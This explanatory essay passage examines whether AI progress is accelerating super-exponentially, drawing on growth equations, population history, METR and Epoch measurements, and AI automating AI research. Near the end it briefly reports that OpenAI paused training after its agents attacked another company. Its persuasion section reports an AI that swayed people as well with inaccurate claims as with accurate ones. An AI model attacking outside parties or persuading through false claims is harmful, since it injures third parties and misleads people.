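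This calculation is only an illustration, because the true share may be different and 180% was the largest increase, not the average. It also assumes that machines help only with coding. If AI learned to do the design and testing too, the limit would rise. A lead across all the necessary skills could therefore affect the final product much more than a lead in one skill, which can have a small effect.

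### A single gain in ability

Hanson made a related point in the 1998 discussion of Vinge's idea. A one-time gain in ability raises output once but doesn't raise its growth rate. Suppose an economy grows at 2% a year and everyone in it becomes 20% more productive. Output jumps by 20%, which is about nine years of ordinary growth, and then continues to grow at 2%. Forecasters would soon adjust to the change.

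The conclusion is less clear if the gain makes people or machines better at research, because research affects growth. We can use the equation for AI capability, dA/dt = kA^r, to see what happens. Doubling the speed of research doubles k. When r is 1, the growth rate is k, so it doubles permanently. When r is below 1, A after a long time is approximately

A ≈ [(1 − r)kt]^(1/(1−r))

and its growth rate is 1/((1 − r)t), which no longer depends on k. The growth rate doubles at first, then gradually returns to what it would have been. In the meantime, however, capability has pulled ahead of its old path. It ends up about 4 times as high as it would otherwise have been if r is 0.5, and 10 times as high if r is 0.7.

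Hanson's rule therefore holds for ordinary production. It also holds in the long run for research with r below 1, although the eventual gain can be much larger than the original one. If r is 1 or more, even a single gain has a lasting effect on growth. Whether growth is super-exponential depends only on r, not on the gain itself.

### Machines against expert persuaders

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that machines can gain much of a lead in some important skills. They argue that chess is unusual because human limitations matter so much in it. Other tasks involve so much unavoidable uncertainty that trained people may already be close to the best possible performance. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

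*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on persuasion, with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI, and then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants which kind of partner they had. They compared the change in ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something non-political.

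The human persuaders included ordinary members of the public, the winners of a tournament with 1,154 entrants, 19 professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
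| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI led the elite debaters by only four or five points on a scale of 100, but that was more than their own 3.6-point lead over random members of the public. In the researchers' main estimates, no individual persuader matched the AI's average. Coaching didn't help the debaters much. In two four-hour sessions, 43 of them could talk to the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which could have been chance, whereas Xiong gained more from practising against Leela.

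The AI seems to have won by quantity. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. The limit cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the groups, the number of such claims predicted persuasion well, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. So the AI's lead resembles Vinge's weak superhumanity.

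In the fourth experiment, the AI and 18 canvassers from a fundraising company tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, leaving the AI with a lead of 1.5 points. Four and a half months after the appeals for donations, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on new donations. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers by text, so the results may not apply to a friend's advice or a speech. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would make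 the effect last.

These results refute the idea that expert persuaders are already about as persuasive as anyone can be, at least in short written conversations, but they don't quite refute Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. People who change their minds about a policy aren't necessarily acting against their interests, and a gift of a few pence to a children's charity is a very mild test of whether an AI could talk people into harming themselves.

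### Machines against expert forecasters

Forecasting is the other skill in which Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to keep up with AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench test asks language models and people to estimate the probability of future events, so no model can have learned the answers in training. Forecasts are graded by Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25.

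In October 2025, the best language model scored 0.101, adjusted for question difficulty, while superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments, scored 0.081 (lower is better). Extending the trend, the institute estimated that models would catch up in about November 2026, with a margin of error of a year or more. In a public tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus in the summer of 2025, a system from the British company Mantic came eighth out of more than 500 entrants. The tournament rewards answering many questions and updating the answers often, which is easier for a program than for a person.

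By 2025, machines could outperform most human forecasters but not the best ones. Those results predate the strongest models of 2026, so machines may have caught up since. Matching the superforecasters would not prove Narayanan and Kapoor wrong, because they predicted only that machines would not do much better than people. If people are close to the limit, machine scores should level off soon after they reach 0.081. If not, the scores should keep improving, and machines would let anyone allowed to use them forecast further ahead, including people trying to predict what other machines will do.

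## Whether AI progress is super-exponential, and whether anyone could tell

An earlier super-exponential curve, the growth of the world's population, can help us judge whether AI progress will keep accelerating. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published an equation in *Science* according to which the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, and about 8.3 billion people are alive.

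### The doomsday equation

In most species, crowding slows growth because animals compete for food and space. Von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that people are different because they communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population might live better and grow faster. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958 and obtained

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

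where N is the number of people and t is the date in years. Because the exponent is so close to 1, the population doubles roughly every time the remaining years halve. In the equation for AI capability, dA/dt = kA^r, this corresponds to an r of about 2. The typical error of the fit was 7%, and the researchers gave the final date a margin of five and a half years.

The table compares their equation with the mid-year populations in Infoplease's *Total Population of the World by Decade, 1950-2050*, in billions.

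| Year | Equation | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.8 |

For three decades, the actual population was larger than the equation predicted. In Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), the economist Javier Birchenall points out that the equation was more accurate than the standard projections of the 1960s and 1970s, which were repeatedly too low. In 1987, Umpleby published an article in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), the population began to fall behind the equation's predictions in about 1993.

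But the acceleration had ended thirty years earlier. Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* dates the highest growth rate, just over 2% a year, to 1963. In the equation, the rate keeps rising, from 1.6% in 1963 to 3% in 1993 and 15% in 2020, but by 2020 the real rate was below 1%. Anyone who checked the equation against population size would have thought it still fit well a generation after growth had stopped being super-exponential.

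In Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, the demographer Dalkhat Ediev explains the change. Growth had sped up mainly because fewer children died, and that could not continue once child mortality was low. People also began to want smaller families, and in surveys almost everywhere they now say they would like about two children. Ediev still thinks the equation may have captured a real feedback loop, in which more people produced more knowledge and more knowledge kept more people alive. Birchenall objects that the equation turned a temporary pattern into a universal law. Birchenall is similarly cautious about AI, where rapid progress may be real and important without leading to endless acceleration.

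Von Foerster would probably have agreed. He set doomsday on his own 115th birthday, and Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he didn't expect an infinite population. Rocha (2026), who discussed the paper with him, recalls in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* that he wanted to show that forecasts from past data fail for systems that can regulate themselves. The doomsday paper proposed a "peoplo-stat", a social version of a thermostat that would hold the birth rate down. Families in most countries then reduced the birth rate without such a system.

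### Whether growth had been accelerating all along

The economist Michael Kremer worked out the feedback loop in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). More people have more ideas, everyone can use an idea once one person has had it, and better techniques let the same land feed more people. Kremer found that for most of the last million years, the population's percentage growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. He also compared regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, the regions ranked in technology by order of size, with Eurasia and Africa together the most advanced, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania.

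In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman fitted a similar equation to about twelve thousand years of world economic output, allowing for random shocks. His central estimate was that output would become infinite in 2047. He didn't believe this either, but took it as a sign that the world economy is less stable than its steady recent growth suggests.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel objected that the early data are too poor to support such equations. Most figures for ancient populations are informed guesses, and small errors in two of them can reverse the apparent change in the growth rate between them. Garfinkel thought that slow growth followed by a single large speed-up around the Industrial Revolution would explain the record about as well as continuous acceleration.

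More recent estimates partly support Garfinkel. Von Foerster's equation gives a population of 95 million for the year 1, while most modern estimates are at least 170 million, so population has grown less since then than the equation implies. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko fitted data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that population at first grew exponentially, multiplying by about 2.7 every 3,000 years. Growth then sped up gradually, and began to follow a curve like von Foerster's only in about 1700. This gradual change differs somewhat from Garfinkel's single speed-up, but it also means that hyperbolic growth began much more recently than two thousand years ago.

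Researchers still disagree about when population growth was super-exponential, even though the period is over and people are easy to define and count. AI progress is harder to judge because it is still under way and researchers haven't agreed on what to count.

### Faster than exponential without reaching infinity

In von Foerster's equation, as in every case of dA/dt = kA^r with r above 1, growth that is faster than exponential must reach infinity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that this is a peculiarity of that family of equations. If capability grows at a rate f(A) that depends on its present level in any other way, the time it takes to climb from a starting level A₀ to infinity is

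∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

Capability reaches infinity at a finite date only if this total is finite. Ord, the paper's author, calls this the blow-up condition.

His example of growth that fails the condition is dA/dt = A log A. The growth rate, log A, rises with A, so each doubling is quicker than the last. If A starts at 2, the first doubling takes 0.69 units of time, the second 0.41, the third 0.29 and the hundredth only 0.01. But the doubling times shrink so slowly that their sum has no upper limit, so A is finite on every date. The first ten doublings take 2.4 units, the first thousand take 6.9 and the first million take 13.8.

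Ord thinks this kind of growth is more likely than it looks, because AI improves in steps. Developers have to finish one system before it can help build the next, and the time this takes is the generation time. If a generation always takes at least a week, at most 52 fit into a year. Each brings a finite improvement, so capability can't become infinite, however large the improvements are.

For a finite-time singularity, generation times must shrink towards zero, and quickly enough. If successive generations take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, they will eventually use up any number of years, although it takes more than 12,000 generations to use up ten. If each takes half as long as the one before, all of them fit into two years. The size of the improvements hardly matters, provided that together they add up without limit. Ord gives two extreme cases:

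- The nth generation takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A, an astronomically large gain, but A never becomes infinite.
- The nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A, but A reaches infinity after about 101 years.

A shrinking doubling time doesn't prove that generations are getting shorter. If every generation takes exactly a year and squares the capability A of the one before, A goes from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 in four years. The first year contains one doubling, the second two, the third four and the fourth eight. The doubling time therefore falls from twelve months to six, three and one and a half, and keeps halving, even though each generation still takes a year.

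Ord doubts that generation times can get close to zero. He lists feedback loops that take decades (a new way of manufacturing chips), months (better training methods) and seconds (changes to the software around a model). A system might redesign that software many times in an hour, but the gains would soon run out if the model itself stayed the same.

A rising growth rate therefore doesn't always lead to infinity. If some measure of AI grows by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on, it multiplies by 310 in a year but never becomes infinite. The curve 10/(10 − t), where t is in months, looks much less alarming at first, with monthly growth of 11%, then 12.5%, then 14%. After nine months it has grown only tenfold, compared with 34-fold for the first measure, but it goes to infinity at the end of the tenth month.

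### When the shape depends on the scale

Progress in chess is linear when measured in Elo points and exponential when measured in the odds of winning. Current AI results have the same ambiguity. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best score of 0.5% at the test's release in March 2026 and 30% in July. It gave a comparable score of 62.7% for early September in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Measured in percentage points, progress sped up from about 7 points a month to about 24. But the ratio of points scored to points missed grew roughly threefold a month in both periods, which is steady exponential growth. Three results from different models are too few to establish either trend, and even with more results we would not know which scale to use.

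Whether growth is super-exponential can depend on the scale used to measure it. If dA/dt = A log A, then A grows super-exponentially, but log A grows at a constant percentage rate, which is ordinary exponential growth. A finite-time singularity is harder to remove by changing the scale, because when a quantity goes to infinity, its logarithm does too. Ord shows that the same holds for any two measures if neither can grow without limit unless the other does.

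Some measures, such as reliability, can't grow without limit. Suppose a system makes a mistake in 10% of the hours it works, and its error rate falls by one percentage point a month. Its reliability rises in a straight line from 90% to 100%. Its average time between mistakes, however, rises from 10 hours to about 11, 12.5 and 14 in the first three months, reaches 50 after eight months and 100 after nine, and becomes infinite after ten. This is the curve 10/(10 − t) multiplied by ten. The infinity means only that the system no longer makes that kind of mistake. Ord compares it to the infinity in early equations for the edge of a black hole, which physicists later traced to their choice of coordinates.

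Defining the singularity by the shape of a curve creates a serious difficulty. If the definition requires super-exponential growth, two people who agree about everything an AI can do may disagree about whether a singularity is happening, because they have chosen different units. The units matter less if the definition requires a finite-time singularity, but almost nobody expects one. The definition works only if it specifies a quantity with a natural unit that matters to people, such as population, economic output or the years it takes to develop a new drug. A forecaster can then say how far ahead she can predict that quantity, and she may find that AI capability is accelerating while the quantity is not.

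### Why a stretch of data can't settle it

Measurements over a limited range can't show whether a curve will reach infinity, because that depends on its whole future course. Growth might follow A² up to some level and then slow down, as population growth did, or it might look ordinary for a long time and speed up later. Ord accepts that a measured r above 1 is some evidence for an explosion, but thinks we also need to know whether r is changing and how far generation times can fall.

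Small errors in r matter a great deal near the dividing line of 1. If r is 1.01 and the first doubling takes four months, each doubling is 0.7% shorter than the last, and capability reaches infinity after 48 years. If r is 0.99, each doubling is 0.7% longer and capability never reaches infinity. No existing test of AI could detect a 0.7% change in doubling time.

A slowdown is just as hard to see coming. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argued that natural growth always follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling. When an S-curve has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the exponential that matches its early growth is higher than the curve by p/(1 − p). The gap is 1% when the curve is at 1% of its ceiling and only 15% when it is at 13%, the point at which Modis thought most people would notice the gap. By then the ceiling is less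 than eight times the current level.

Modis misjudged several ceilings himself. He expected Internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33% of the population after ten years, and to grow much further only once poorer countries had built the infrastructure. But about two-thirds of the world's population was online by 2024. He also expected the number of transistors on the best chips to rise at most eightfold from about 3 billion, but it had reached 114 billion by 2022. He was probably right that these trends must end, but his S-curves were no better than von Foerster's equation at predicting when.

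### The record since 2024

The research organisation METR produces the most widely used measure of general AI progress, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them. The horizon was 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It was about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested a month later.

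METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts the doubling time of AI's time horizon at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Because these periods overlap, a single change of pace could produce all three figures, even without a steady acceleration. If the horizon had doubled every seven months until the end of 2023 and every three months from then on, a trend line starting in 2023 would mix the two rates and give a doubling time between them.

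Later estimates don't show the doubling time shrinking further. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, a stricter measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives roughly four months. Both are longer than the earlier 89 days. The methods differ, so this doesn't prove that progress has slowed, but the later estimates should have been shorter if the acceleration had continued. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about 3.4-fold in six months. That is a doubling every three and a half months, which is roughly consistent with both 89 days and four months.

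The measurements are also becoming less reliable. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. It considers results above 16 hours unreliable because its tasks are too short, so the newest models have reached the limit of the test. The horizon also behaves like the average time between mistakes, so it could rise ever faster towards infinity simply because models had stopped failing at the test's software tasks, even if they were still poor at learning from experience or having original ideas.

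Epoch AI, another research group, combines many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Like Elo, the index is logarithmic, so each extra point multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. If the index rises in a straight line over time, those odds grow exponentially. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

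Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that after April 2024 the best score rose about 90% faster than before, at 15 points a year. With data up to September 2026, Epoch puts the pace since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The gaps between the four models above instead suggest about 9 or 10 points a year at first, then 11 or 12, then 16. But these rates depend heavily on the choice of models, and GPT-5 may have fallen a little below the trend. Epoch's figures are better evidence because they use the whole series.

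Both measures fit exponential growth that sped up once, around 2024, and has kept roughly the same pace since. The errors are large enough that a gentle continuing acceleration could go undetected.

They also don't show what caused the speed-up. According to *Tom's Hardware* (2026), Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026, 77% more than the year before. If steady progress needs spending to grow that fast, AI is not yet improving itself fast enough to sustain progress on its own, and progress would slow when spending growth slowed.

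### AI systems that do AI research

If a feedback loop is starting, it should appear first inside the companies that build AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate Claude's role in it.

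A share of the work is not a rate of progress. The steps that people still do limit the gain, so automating a share s makes research at most 1/(1 − s) times as fast:

| Share of research automated | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

If the automated share of research rose by the same number of percentage points every month, the limit on research speed would stay low most of the time and then rise steeply, following a curve shaped like von Foerster's. Slow progress at 26% automation is therefore poor evidence about progress at 95%. In practice, other bottlenecks such as computing power would probably cut the rise short. The steep part of the curve would then be the limited burst of super-exponential growth that Ord expects before progress settles at a faster exponential rate.

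OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *Help Net Security* reported that the agents had still needed human help on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

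These findings are compatible because writing code has become much faster, while choosing problems and judging results still depend on people. An explosion would need each round of improvement to speed up the next by more than the increasing difficulty slows it down, and none of these figures measures whether that is happening.

People may also intervene before the loop closes, as families did with population. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents had attacked another company, and in September it stopped training its most capable models again after a further incident. The same month Amodei called on the industry to control the pace of development. Nobody could have predicted these decisions from a graph of capabilities. The interruptions may be brief, but a forecaster who extends the curve assumes that people won't react as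 capabilities grow.

### How long it would take to notice

Suppose that the time horizon is now 16 hours, and that either it will keep doubling every four months, or the next doubling will take four months and each one after that will be 10% shorter than the one before. In the second case the horizon becomes infinite in 40 months.

| Time from now | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter | Difference |
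|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 128 hours | 167 hours | 1.3 times |
| 2 years | 1,024 hours | 6,600 hours | 6.5 times |
| 3 years | 8,200 hours | 61 million hours | 7,400 times |

After a year, the two predictions differ by 31%, not much more than the correction METR made in March 2026, so nobody could confidently tell them apart. By then, more than a quarter of the time before the predicted infinity would have passed. After two years, the difference would in theory be obvious, with 16 months left.

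But to distinguish the two cases after two years, evaluators would need to know how models perform on tasks that take a person from six months to more than three years. METR's tests already become unreliable at 16 hours. Timing people on three-year tasks would take about as long as the whole explosion. Evaluators could estimate the times instead, but that would add more error.

Generation times would be easier to check, since they require no tests. Ord suggests that governments could require the leading developers to report them. Public release dates are a poor substitute, because companies decide when to release a model and what counts as a new one. If reported generation times stopped falling at a few months, a finite-time singularity could not happen while they stayed there, though each new system could still be a much larger improvement than the last.
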